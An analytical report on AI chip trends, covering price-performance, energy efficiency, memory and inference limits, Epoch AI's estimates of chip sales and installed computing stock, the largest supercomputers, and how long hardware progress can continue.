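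Two other features of the data raise measured growth in the recent period. One is the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls. It accounted for 10% of spending in late 2024, offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and had no sales a year later. Excluding it lowers the gain over that year from 1.8 times to 1.7 times. The other is the number format used to rate the GB300, whose Total Processing Performance is 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8. Epoch AI evidently used the 4-bit figure. Changing only that figure to the 8-bit one lowers the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40%.

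The 49% figure reasonably describes what the average dollar bought on paper in those three years, but it is weak evidence that chips now improve faster than they did before 2021.

### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap

In the table, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 1.9 times as much. Much of this advantage comes from how Epoch AI had to define the price. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so its price includes a large profit margin. Google and Amazon mainly use their chips in their own data centres and rent them out from there, so Epoch AI estimated what they pay their manufacturing partners, which is the production cost plus the partner's smaller margin.

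That is a sensible price for Google, which obtains computing power at that cost, apart from what it spends on its own chip designers. It isn't what anyone else would pay. If Google sold the TPU v6e at 2.5 times its procurement cost, the chip would offer an outside buyer no more peak performance per dollar than a GB300. Google has recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, but Epoch AI's data doesn't yet include those sales.

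### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's 2016 and 2025 chips. After inflation, the GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch and has roughly 200 times its Total Processing Performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. The speeds in the previous section give a slightly lower ratio of 177, presumably because Epoch AI used a slower version of the P100. Other measures give very different answers:

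| Measure | GB300 relative to P100 | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit operations per second | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| Total Processing Performance, GB300 at 8 bits | 118 | 21 |
| Total Processing Performance, GB300 at 4 bits | 177 | 32 |
| Operations per second in each chip's fastest format | 708 | 129 |

(The first row uses the 80 trillion FLOP/s that Epoch AI lists for the GB300's processor.)

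The top row understates the gain for AI, because AI developers don't buy a GB300 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The bottom row counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. As a compromise, Total Processing Performance counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. This understates the gain for a developer whose model works just as well in 4 bits and overstates it for one who needs 16 bits.

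### Performance per watt

Electricity costs less than the chip itself. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power that AI data centres use, so a data centre needs about 1,750 watts for each H100. Running one at full load for four years takes about 61,000 kilowatt-hours, or $6,100 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is a fifth of the chip's price. Buyers care about efficiency mostly because a data centre has a limited power supply, and more efficient chips can do more with it.

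Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. This matches the title, since growth of 40% a year means doubling every 2.06 years. Epoch AI's 2026 overview of AI chips also gives 40% a year but pairs it with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29%. Epoch AI's page on energy use repeats the 40%, so the doubling time should be two years, as Rahman found.

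The slower rate does fit Nvidia's recent chips better, though. These are their dense 16-bit speeds divided by their power limits:

| Chip | Year | Trillion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 0.07 |
| V100 | 2017 | 0.42 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.41 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 |

Efficiency grew by 27% a year from the V100 to the B200. From the A100 to the B200 it grew 2.9-fold in four years, or 30% a year, whereas Rahman's trend of 40% a year would have produced a 3.8-fold gain. That trend also covers chips from other companies, including Meta's MTIA, which at 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt was 50% more efficient than the H100. The arrival of matrix units, which made the V100 six times as efficient as the P100 at the same 300 watts, probably raised the trend as well. So 40% describes the long record of leading chips, but a forecast for Nvidia's chips at a fixed format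 should use a rate closer to 30%.

According to Epoch AI, power per dollar has stayed roughly constant because efficiency and price-performance have improved at about the same rate. The GB300 draws 4.7 times as much power as the P100 and costs 5.5 times as much, so watts per dollar fell only 15% over nine years. Companies that double their spending on chips can therefore expect to need nearly twice the electricity.

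### Why chips fall short of their peak speed

A chip reaches peak performance only if its arithmetic units never have to wait for data. Most AI chips hold a model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can move to or from this memory each second. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends a method called roofline analysis for finding out whether memory or arithmetic limits a given task. In its simplest form:

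attainable speed = the smaller of peak performance and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Nvidia lists the H100's memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. In a language model with 8-bit parameters, each parameter takes up one byte. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read every parameter and use it for one multiplication and one addition. At two operations per byte, the H100 can do at most 6.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak 8-bit speed.

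If the chip serves many users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. By this formula, about 300 simultaneous users would be enough to reach peak speed. In practice, the chip must also store and read a separate record of each user's conversation (the key-value cache), and with long conversations these records can take more memory than the model. Training and reading a user's prompt depend less on bandwidth because they process many tokens together.

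Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI found that memory capacity doubled every 4 years and bandwidth every 4.1 years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic speed. At those rates, speed grows 20-fold in ten years but bandwidth only fivefold, a gap engineers call the memory wall. Some designers avoid it by putting the memory on the processor die. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chip, which uses no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and moves 150 trillion bytes a second, roughly 15 times as many as a B200.

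The speed of the links between chips also limits performance. Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers split them across several, which must exchange intermediate results for every token. The H100's NVLink connection has about seven times the bandwidth of PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. Performance also depends on how many chips share such fast links. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article by the venture-capital firm Wing, reports tests of the B200 by the research company SemiAnalysis. Running the language model DeepSeek R1, each B200 produced 941 tokens a second in a server with 8 GPUs and 4,130 in a rack that linked 72.

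Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a chip achieves on real work. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so at two operations per parameter the B200 in the small server was doing about 70 trillion useful FLOP/s, or 1.5% of its peak 8-bit speed. Utilisation in the large rack was about 7%. Both are far below the 40% that Pilz and colleagues assumed for training.

Software can change utilisation just as much. Wing also reports that AMD's MI355X ran another language model at 192 tokens a second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to the software that runs the model. This 19-fold gain would not appear in any trend in chip specifications, because the hardware was the same.

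Peak speed can therefore overstate or understate how useful a chip is. Extra arithmetic units do little to speed up work that memory limits, so a faster chip may help a buyer less than its specifications suggest. The H20 has only a third of the H100's Total Processing Performance per dollar, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4 trillion bytes a second, so it can generate tokens faster when few users share the chip.

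### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index, which takes these limits into account by comparing chips on their memory and the links between chips as well as their arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Its unit is the inference capacity of one GB300. The figures are modelled estimates for agent workloads, in which an AI model carries out a long task by itself, using tools and repeatedly returning to a growing record of its work.

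In Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Li estimates that a GB300 has roughly 25 times the capacity of an H100 on these workloads, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high.

Memory doesn't explain this by itself either, since the GB300 has about 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth and 3.5 times its memory. The links between GPUs explain part of it. In Li's model, a GB300 in a 72-GPU rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same type of processor in a group of eight. The remaining difference, between the eight-GPU systems, is a factor of 13.

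Memory capacity probably matters more than the ratio of 3.5 suggests, because the model's parameters take up a fixed amount of it. Imagine a model that needs 500 billion bytes. Eight H100s have 640 billion bytes in total, which leaves 140 billion for users' records. Eight of the newer GPUs have about 2,240 billion, which leaves 1,740 billion, or 12 times as much. An experiment by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius also points to memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that they ran coding agents on eight B300s and found that 60% of the work of reading prompts was recomputing material the system had already processed. Adding shared storage for that material raised output 3.7-fold. (WEKA sells such storage.)

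Direct measurements also show a large gap between the two generations. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays recorded coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can serve at once within set speed targets. In results that NVIDIA published, the GB300 supported 57.5 agents per GPU and the H200 1.4, a ratio of 41. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so Li's factor of 25 over the H100 doesn't look exaggerated. Per megawatt, the GB300 supported 24 times as many agents as the H200, although its peak 8-bit speed per watt is only about 1.3 times as high.

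Ratios like these depend heavily on how fast each user's output has to be. Nexithon Technologies cites a test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack by the benchmarking group MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 32 per user. With five requests, a system of the same type produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. An older chip can serve very few users at a demanding speed target, which makes the newer chip's advantage look enormous. The ratio could be much smaller with a looser target.

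The index also gives a larger gain in price-performance than Total Processing Performance does. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 costs about 1.6 times as much as an H100 at its 2025 price. If it has 25 times the capacity, a dollar spent on GB300s buys about 15 times as much agent work as a dollar spent on H100s, compared with 2.3 times as much Total Processing Performance. The true advantage is smaller, because these prices don't include the rest of the rack.

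In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power rose about 1.8-fold. Switching from H100s to GB300s could sustain that rate for only about four years. The GB300 has ten times the H100's capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power (25 divided by 2.5), so even a complete switch would raise the average tenfold at most.

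## Chips made, computing power sold and computing power installed

"AI chip production" can mean the number of chips sold, the computing power of those chips, the computing power of all chips in service, or the size of the largest single site. These quantities grew at very different rates between 2024 and 2025:

| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, January to September | 6.0 million | 7.7 million | 1.3 times |
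| Computing power sold, January to September | 3.4 million H100-equivalents | 9.7 million | 2.8 times |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date, end of year | about 7 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million | 3 times |
| Largest single site, end of year | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 470,000 | 4.7 times |

The first two rows add up the entries in a table of chip sales that Epoch AI published in January 2026. They stop at September because the table covers only part of the last quarter of 2025. The last row comes from Epoch AI's list of large data centres.

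An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Sales*, the Epoch AI database behind these figures, converts chips to this unit by dividing their dense 8-bit peak speed by the H100's. An A100 counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents, Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.67 and a GB200 as 2.5. Epoch AI notes that the choice of 8 bits usually matters little, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves. Rubin is an exception, counting as 8.8 H100-equivalents at 8 bits but only 4.0 at 16 bits, so its sales will raise measured growth much more in this unit than in 16-bit FLOP/s.

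Roughly 20 million chips had shipped by late 2025, with a combined computing power of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The two figures match by coincidence. Nvidia's chips made up half of the total but provided more than 60% of the computing power.

Not all the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was running by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at that point if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two. A short delay makes a large difference only because the total is growing so fast. The cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks.

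### How sales can surge while the stock grows more slowly

If the stock at the start of a year is S and companies buy F during the year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 + F/S (ignoring chips that fail). A jump in sales therefore raises the stock's growth rate less when many chips are already in use.

Nvidia's quarterly sales, for example, rose 5.8-fold during 2023, from 77,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 450,000 a year later. But the stock grew only 2.8-fold, from about 600,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end, as Nvidia sold 1.1 million during the year. Of the initial stock, Nvidia had sold 269,000 in 2022 and the rest earlier.

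When sales growth slows, the stock grows faster than annual sales. In 2025 the world's stock tripled, while sales were 2.7 times those of 2024. If companies had bought 13 million H100-equivalents in both 2026 and 2027, as they did in 2025, the stock would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in the first year and 1.4 in the second.

If sales grow by the same factor g every year, the stock eventually grows by g a year too. The latest year's sales then make up 1 − 1/g of the stock, which is 57% if g is 2.3 and 70% if g is 3.3, so old chips soon become a small part of the total. According to Epoch AI, the H100's generation (Hopper) provided 77% of the computing power of Nvidia's stock at the end of 2024, the A100's (Ampere) 21% and the V100's (Volta) only 2%.

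### Estimating Nvidia's installed stock

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each model it sold. In February 2025 Epoch AI worked out the stock from that revenue and from a list of known computing clusters, in seven steps:

1. Count the GPUs of each model that started work in known clusters each month, and remove those that their owners later replaced.
2. Multiply each count by an estimated price, which starts at the launch price and falls by 30% a year.
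3. Move Nvidia's revenue three months later, to allow for the time between a sale and the chip's first use.
4. Take 80% of data-centre revenue as spending on AI chips (most of the rest is networking equipment), divide it by the spending in known clusters, and scale up every model by that ratio.
5. Multiply the number of each model by its dense 16-bit speed and add up the results.
6. Subtract chips that have probably failed, assuming an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.
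7. Fit an exponential trend to the resulting series.

Suppose that known clusters added 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each and 20,000 A100s at $10,000 each in one quarter, for a total of $800 million. If Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $5 billion, the 80% share is $4 billion, five times the known spending. Multiplying both chip counts by five gives an estimate of 100,000 of each model installed, with a combined speed of 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. This ratio is realistic because the known clusters account for about 20% of spending.

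Missing clusters have little effect on this method because it takes total spending from revenue and uses the list only to divide that spending among chip models. The results would be skewed if secretive buyers preferred different chips from those in the known clusters. As a partial test, Epoch AI removed the largest cluster in every quarter and repeated the calculation, and estimated growth rose only from 2.3 to 2.4 times a year.

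The stock of computing power grew 149-fold in 5.75 years, from 2.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in the first quarter of 2019 to 3.90 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in the last quarter of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Growth between those endpoints averaged 2.39× per year (149^(1/5.75)), slightly above the fitted rate of 2.3×.

Epoch AI also varied its main assumptions:

| Assumption | Values tested | Yearly growth | Latest total (FLOP/s) |
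|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in price | 10% to 40% | 2.3 to 2.4 | 3 to 5 × 10²¹ |
| Delay before first use | 1 and 6 months | 2.3 to 2.4 | 3 to 5 × 10²¹ |
| Average life of a GPU | 3 and 9 years | 2.3 | 3 to 4 × 10²¹ |

The growth rate is much more certain than the total, because an assumption that overstates every year's figure by the same percentage raises the total but doesn't change the growth rate. The totals in these tests also range more widely than the published 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹.

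The assumption about failures has the weakest evidence. One study of 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in a supercomputer implied an average of 2.9 years between failures. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures during a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, or about one per GPU every nine years. Epoch AI chose five years as a middle value. The choice hardly affects estimated growth, because most of the chips at any date are too new to have failed.

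Epoch AI left Google's TPUs out of this estimate but suggested that they might provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. Its later sales data points to a much smaller amount. According to that data, Google bought TPUs equivalent to about 0.9 million H100s from late 2022 to the end of 2024, while Nvidia sold the equivalent of 4.7 million from the start of 2022 to the end of 2024.

### A dataset of sales by five designers

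Epoch AI released its chip sales database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts global AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. The database covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024.

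Epoch AI now estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's reported revenue from AI computing hardware, rather than from a list of clusters. It splits that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell chips for the quarter ending in January 2025. At $37,000 each, that is about 300,000 GPUs. Two of the three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of them appear in the table for the last quarter of that year.

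Google doesn't report TPU numbers, so Epoch AI estimated them from the revenue of Broadcom, the chip designer through which Google buys TPUs. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Custom AI chips made up 65 to 70% of it, and Meta accounted for about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI divided this spending by the estimated price of each TPU. A TPU v6e, for example, costs about $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays about $4,100 for it at Broadcom's margin of around 60%. The least certain step is dividing the spending among TPU versions, for which Epoch AI relied largely on conversations with experts.

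Epoch AI also estimated the number of AMD chips from revenue. AMD said its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI divided that by prices such as $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X.

Huawei publishes much less, so Epoch AI combined outside analysts' estimates, which disagree widely. For 2025, the research company SemiAnalysis estimated the number of Huawei's Ascend chips at about 800,000, while the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000. Epoch AI chose a figure close to SemiAnalysis's. Huawei's chips come to about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the year, around 4% of the world total, so even a large error would barely change the estimate of global growth.

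The estimate for Amazon was much too high. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, which describes an early version of the method, estimated that two data centres Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and assumed that these were about half of all Trainium2 chips. The January table therefore listed 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that number. The correction removes about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 4% of the world total at the end of 2025.

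### From 3.3 to 2.5 times a year

Epoch AI estimated from the January data that growth since 2022 was 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. It described this as growth in total available computing capacity, but it fitted the line to quarterly sales. Sales and total capacity can grow at different rates for years at a time, as 2023 showed.

The changing coverage also affects the estimated growth rate. Amazon, AMD and Huawei enter the data late, and in Epoch AI's table they provide 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Part of the rise at that point therefore comes from adding companies that were already selling chips. Epoch AI expected little effect because it put their share of production below 10% in early 2024. A line fitted to the 14 quarters with complete Nvidia data, from April 2022 to September 2025, gives growth of 3.3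 times a year for Nvidia alone and 3.9 for all five designers. Including the partial quarters at either end lowers the five-designer figure to 3.4, close to the published 3.3, which suggests that Epoch AI included them.

Growth was also more uneven than a single rate shows. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, then almost sixfold in the following year as the H100 replaced the A100. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, Juniewicz and You separated this surge from later growth, which gave the rate of about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months.

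Nvidia's sales were already growing more slowly in the January table, at a yearly rate of 2.6 between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The earlier fit combined this period with the 2023 surge, so the revision doesn't mean that growth suddenly fell in 2026.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence for this wasn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. 2.5 is the better figure for a forecast that starts from today's sales.

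### More chips or more powerful chips

The number of chips sold grew by 29% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. Computing power per chip grew by a factor of 2.21, and together these increases account for the 2.8-fold growth in computing power sold. With the corrected Amazon figures, the number of chips sold grew by 20 to 35%, depending on how many of its older chips Amazon installed in 2024.

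The split changes a great deal from year to year. For Nvidia, the table gives:

| Period | Computing power sold | Chips sold | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 4.1 times | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | 1.0 times |
| January–September 2024 to January–September 2025 | 2.9 times | 1.2 times | 2.3 times |

(The 2022 data lacks January. Adding an average month lowers the first row to 3.8 and 1.5 times.)

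Nvidia's customers moved from the A100 to the H100 in 2023 and from the H100 to Blackwell in 2025, and most of the growth in computing power sold in those years came from more powerful chips. In 2024 all the growth came from selling more chips, because Nvidia was mainly selling more H100s and the weaker H20 for China held down the average computing power per chip. Unit sales tripled in 2024 but barely grew in 2025, so neither year alone is a good guide to the trend.

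Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, the number of Nvidia chips sold and the computing power per chip contributed almost equally to growth in the total computing power sold. The yearly number of chips sold grew about 5.2-fold and computing power per chip about 5.3-fold, each by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year.

The unit count for 2025 also understates how much more the chip factories had to produce, because each Blackwell GPU has two dies. Nvidia sold about 2.6 million dies in the first nine months of 2024 and 5.3 million in the same months of 2025. The number of dies doubled, and computing power per die grew only 1.4-fold.

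Recent growth in the computing power of Google's TPU shipments has come more from an increase in the number of chips than from more powerful chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so power per chip rose by about a fifth.

### Why the two estimates disagree about 2022

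Epoch AI's two series both cover Nvidia from 2022 to 2024. The stock estimate adds about 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 2022, while the sales data implies only 2.7 × 10²⁰. In H100-equivalents, the full comparison is:

| Year | Added to the stock | Sold during the year | Sold in the 12 months to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 530,000 | 270,000 | – |
| 2023 | 580,000 | 1,100,000 | 720,000 |
| 2024 | 2,500,000 | 3,320,000 | 2,540,000 |

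The last column adjusts for the three-month delay in the stock estimate. After this adjustment, the two series agree almost exactly for 2024 and fairly well for 2023, but they differ much more for 2022.

The delay can't explain the gap. It replaces the last quarter of 2022 with the last quarter of 2021, when Nvidia was selling less, so it should lower the stock estimate. The sales data begins on January 31, 2022, and adding sales for a typical January raises the total to 2.9 × 10²⁰, which closes about a tenth of the gap.

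The range of chips covered doesn't explain much either. The sales data omits Nvidia's less powerful data-centre GPUs, but Epoch AI assigns the revenue from them to the main models. In both series, the A100 also accounts for most of the year's growth.

Most of the gap probably comes from the A100's price. An increase of 5.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s requires 1.67 million A100s. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the financial year that roughly matches 2022, and 80% of that is $12 billion, so the stock estimate implies a price of about $7,000 per chip. That is what remains of a $15,000 launch price after two years of 30% reductions. For the sales data, Epoch AI assumed $10,000 to $15,000. The midpoint of that range is about 1.7 times as high, which accounts for most of the twofold difference. (Epoch AI also assigned 75% of 2022 revenue to computing hardware in the sales data, instead of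 80%.)

The higher price has better support. CNBC reported a price of around $10,000 for an A100 in 2023, when the chip was three years old, and the *Financial Times* reported about the same for the version Nvidia sold in China. The stock series also looks odd compared with Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware, which rose 3.4-fold in the following financial year, from $11.3 billion to $38.9 billion. The stock estimate adds only about 10% more computing power in 2023 than in 2022. The three-month delay explains only part of this difference, by moving Nvidia's very strong last quarter of 2023 into 2024.

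The stock estimate therefore probably overstates growth in 2022 and understates it in 2023. This has little effect on the long-run growth rate of 2.3. Adding sales up to September 2024 to the stock at the end of 2021 gives 3.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the original estimate of about 3.9 million for the end of 2024.

### Checks against shipment counts

Nvidia's unit counts provide a check on Epoch AI's sales estimates that is independent of revenue, which Epoch AI used to produce them. Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell chip as a GPU, so the 6 million GPUs are 3 million chips. Up to October 2025, Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, 8% above his figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15% below.

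Those errors partly cancel. In H100-equivalents, Huang's counts total about 11.6 million and Epoch AI's 10.7 million, a difference of 7%. But because Epoch AI's model has too many older chips and too few newer ones, it may slightly understate recent growth. Epoch AI suggests that it might have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices too high. Nvidia may also have sold more of the cheaper, less powerful Blackwell versions, in which case the true computing power would be lower than Huang's count implies.

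Huang also said that the 4 million Hopper GPUs brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. When Epoch AI divided up Nvidia's revenue, it assigned about $126 billion to them. Rounding and revenue from complete servers may each explain some of the difference.

Outside analysts' estimates are another check on Epoch AI's data. Reuters reported an analyst estimate of about 1 million Nvidia H20s for 2024, close to the 963,000 in Epoch AI's table. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley forecast that the chip manufacturer TSMC would make 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. That forecast was much closer to Amazon's eventual total of 1.4 million than Epoch AI's first estimate was. The data is therefore most reliable for Nvidia, which supplies most of the computing power.

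### The largest machines

Pilz and colleagues studied individual machines instead of total supply, collecting data on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to be on a single campus, use chips suited to AI, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. They calculated growth rates from only the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

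| Measure | Yearly factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |

More chips and faster chips contributed equally to this growth, much as they have to the growth in Nvidia's sales since 2022. The hardware cost of these machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, faster than the number of chips, so the average cost per chip rose about 20% a year. Their power needs doubled each year.

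Companies drove most of this growth. The performance of their leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for those of governments and universities, and companies' share of the total performance in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

The record holders themselves grew more slowly than the trend. In January 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 Hopper GPUs. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast, which makes it 57 times as powerful. Over six years that is only 1.9 times a year, because Summit was far ahead of most other machines when the period began. (A footnote in the paper lists Summit's performance as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but 27,648 V100s reach only a tenth of that.)

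The largest machine's share of the total also fell. Summit had about 13% of the computing power in Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2019, while Colossus had the equivalent of about 5% at the end of 2024. Companies were adding many other large clusters at the same time, so the size of the largest one was a poor guide to world supply.

Since then the record has risen faster. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025. By December 2025 the largest site was Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 470,000. This trend covers less than two years of completed sites, so a few construction schedules can change it considerably.

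The New Carlisle site also shows that chip counts are misleading for comparing clusters. It had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, 3.5 times as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, but only 2.4 times the computing power. It was the world's largest AI data centre but had about 3% of the computing power in operation.

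## How long the hardware trends can last

Designers have made AI chips faster by adding transistors, using shorter number formats, joining several dies and raising power limits. All four methods are getting harder or more expensive. Chip supply depends on a few specialised factories, on electricity, and on whether companies can keep raising their spending.

### Transistors

Nvidia's dies are close to the largest size that lithography machines can expose, so Nvidia now has to add transistors to each die mostly by making the transistors smaller. The number per die rose from 80 billion in the H100 (2022) to 104 billion in the B200 (2024) and 168 billion in Rubin (2026), doubling every 3.7 years. Between the P100 and the H100, it doubled every 2.5 years, partly because the dies were also getting larger.

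Physics also limits how far transistors can shrink. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that smaller transistors need less energy to switch. Below a certain size, heat can switch them by accident, and electrons leak through barriers that should stop them. In 2022 the chip industry's roadmap projected that this kind of shrinking would end around 2028.

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when physical limits would stop GPUs from getting faster. Using data on 1,948 GPUs, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in 32-bit speed. They extended both trends until each reached a limit. The limit for transistor size was most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The number of cores was limited by how few transistors can make a useful core, historically about 600,000. In their median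 projection, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in about 2033. They expected speed to level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Rubin reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, just above the bottom of the forecast range. If 32-bit speed keeps growing as fast as it did from the P100 to Rubin, it will reach the top of the range in about 2034. The forecast is consistent with the data so far, but nobody can test it properly before the plateau is due.

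32-bit speed is also no longer a good guide to physical limits. Each of Rubin's two dies reaches 65 trillion FLOP/s, slightly less than the single die of the H100. By this measure, progress per die stopped in 2022, but only because Nvidia used its new transistors for other things, mostly for matrix units. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left out both matrix units and chips stacked in three dimensions.

Rubin is twice as fast per die as the H100 on 16-bit numbers. That is an increase of 1.19 times a year, which almost exactly matches the growth in transistors. On 8-bit numbers it is 4.4 times as fast per die, or 1.45 times a year. Designers can evidently still beat the transistor trend, but recently they have done so by favouring number formats with fewer bits.

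Transistor density may also rise further than the industry roadmap implies. Veedrac's *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021) disputes that progress is about to end. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu cite Veedrac's estimate that density could still rise 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. At the pace of the last four years, a 20-fold gain would take 16 years. Slow growth in density is well established, but a complete stop around 2030 is much less certain.

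### Number formats

Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below today's 8-bit and 4-bit number formats. Going from 4 bits to 2 would at most double performance again, and a 2-bit number can take only four values.

If number formats stop shrinking, growth in peak speed should slow from about 1.6 times a year towards 1.35 times, the rate for a fixed format. Over five years, peak speed would grow about 4.5 times at the slower rate, compared with about 10 times at the faster one.

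The best objection is that many developers haven't yet used the lower-precision formats their chips support. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model in 16 bits in 2024, for example. On Rubin, moving from 16 bits to 8 gives 4.4 times the peak speed, and moving from 16 to 4 gives nearly 9 times. Such changes could increase the useful work chips do for several years after their specifications stop improving, but each developer can make them only once.

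### More dies and more power

A designer can always add silicon, but the customer has to pay for it. Nvidia's roadmap shows how much this could matter. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, listed the chips he expected from it and his estimates of what each would cost to own. The last two columns divide his figures:

| Chip | Main years of use | Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes/s) | Memory (GB) | Cost | Bandwidth per dollar (million bytes/s) | Memory per $1,000 (GB) |
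|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2023–2024 | 3.6 | 90 | $40,000 | 90 | 2.3 |
| B200 | 2025–2026 | 8 | 192 | $50,000 | 160 | 3.8 |
| R200 Ultra | 2027 | 19.2 | 768 | $100,000 | 192 | 7.7 |
| R300 Ultra | 2027–2028 | 25.6 | 1,000 | $120,000 | 213 | 8.3 |

(The two Ultra chips are versions of Rubin, under the names Dean gave them in April 2025.)

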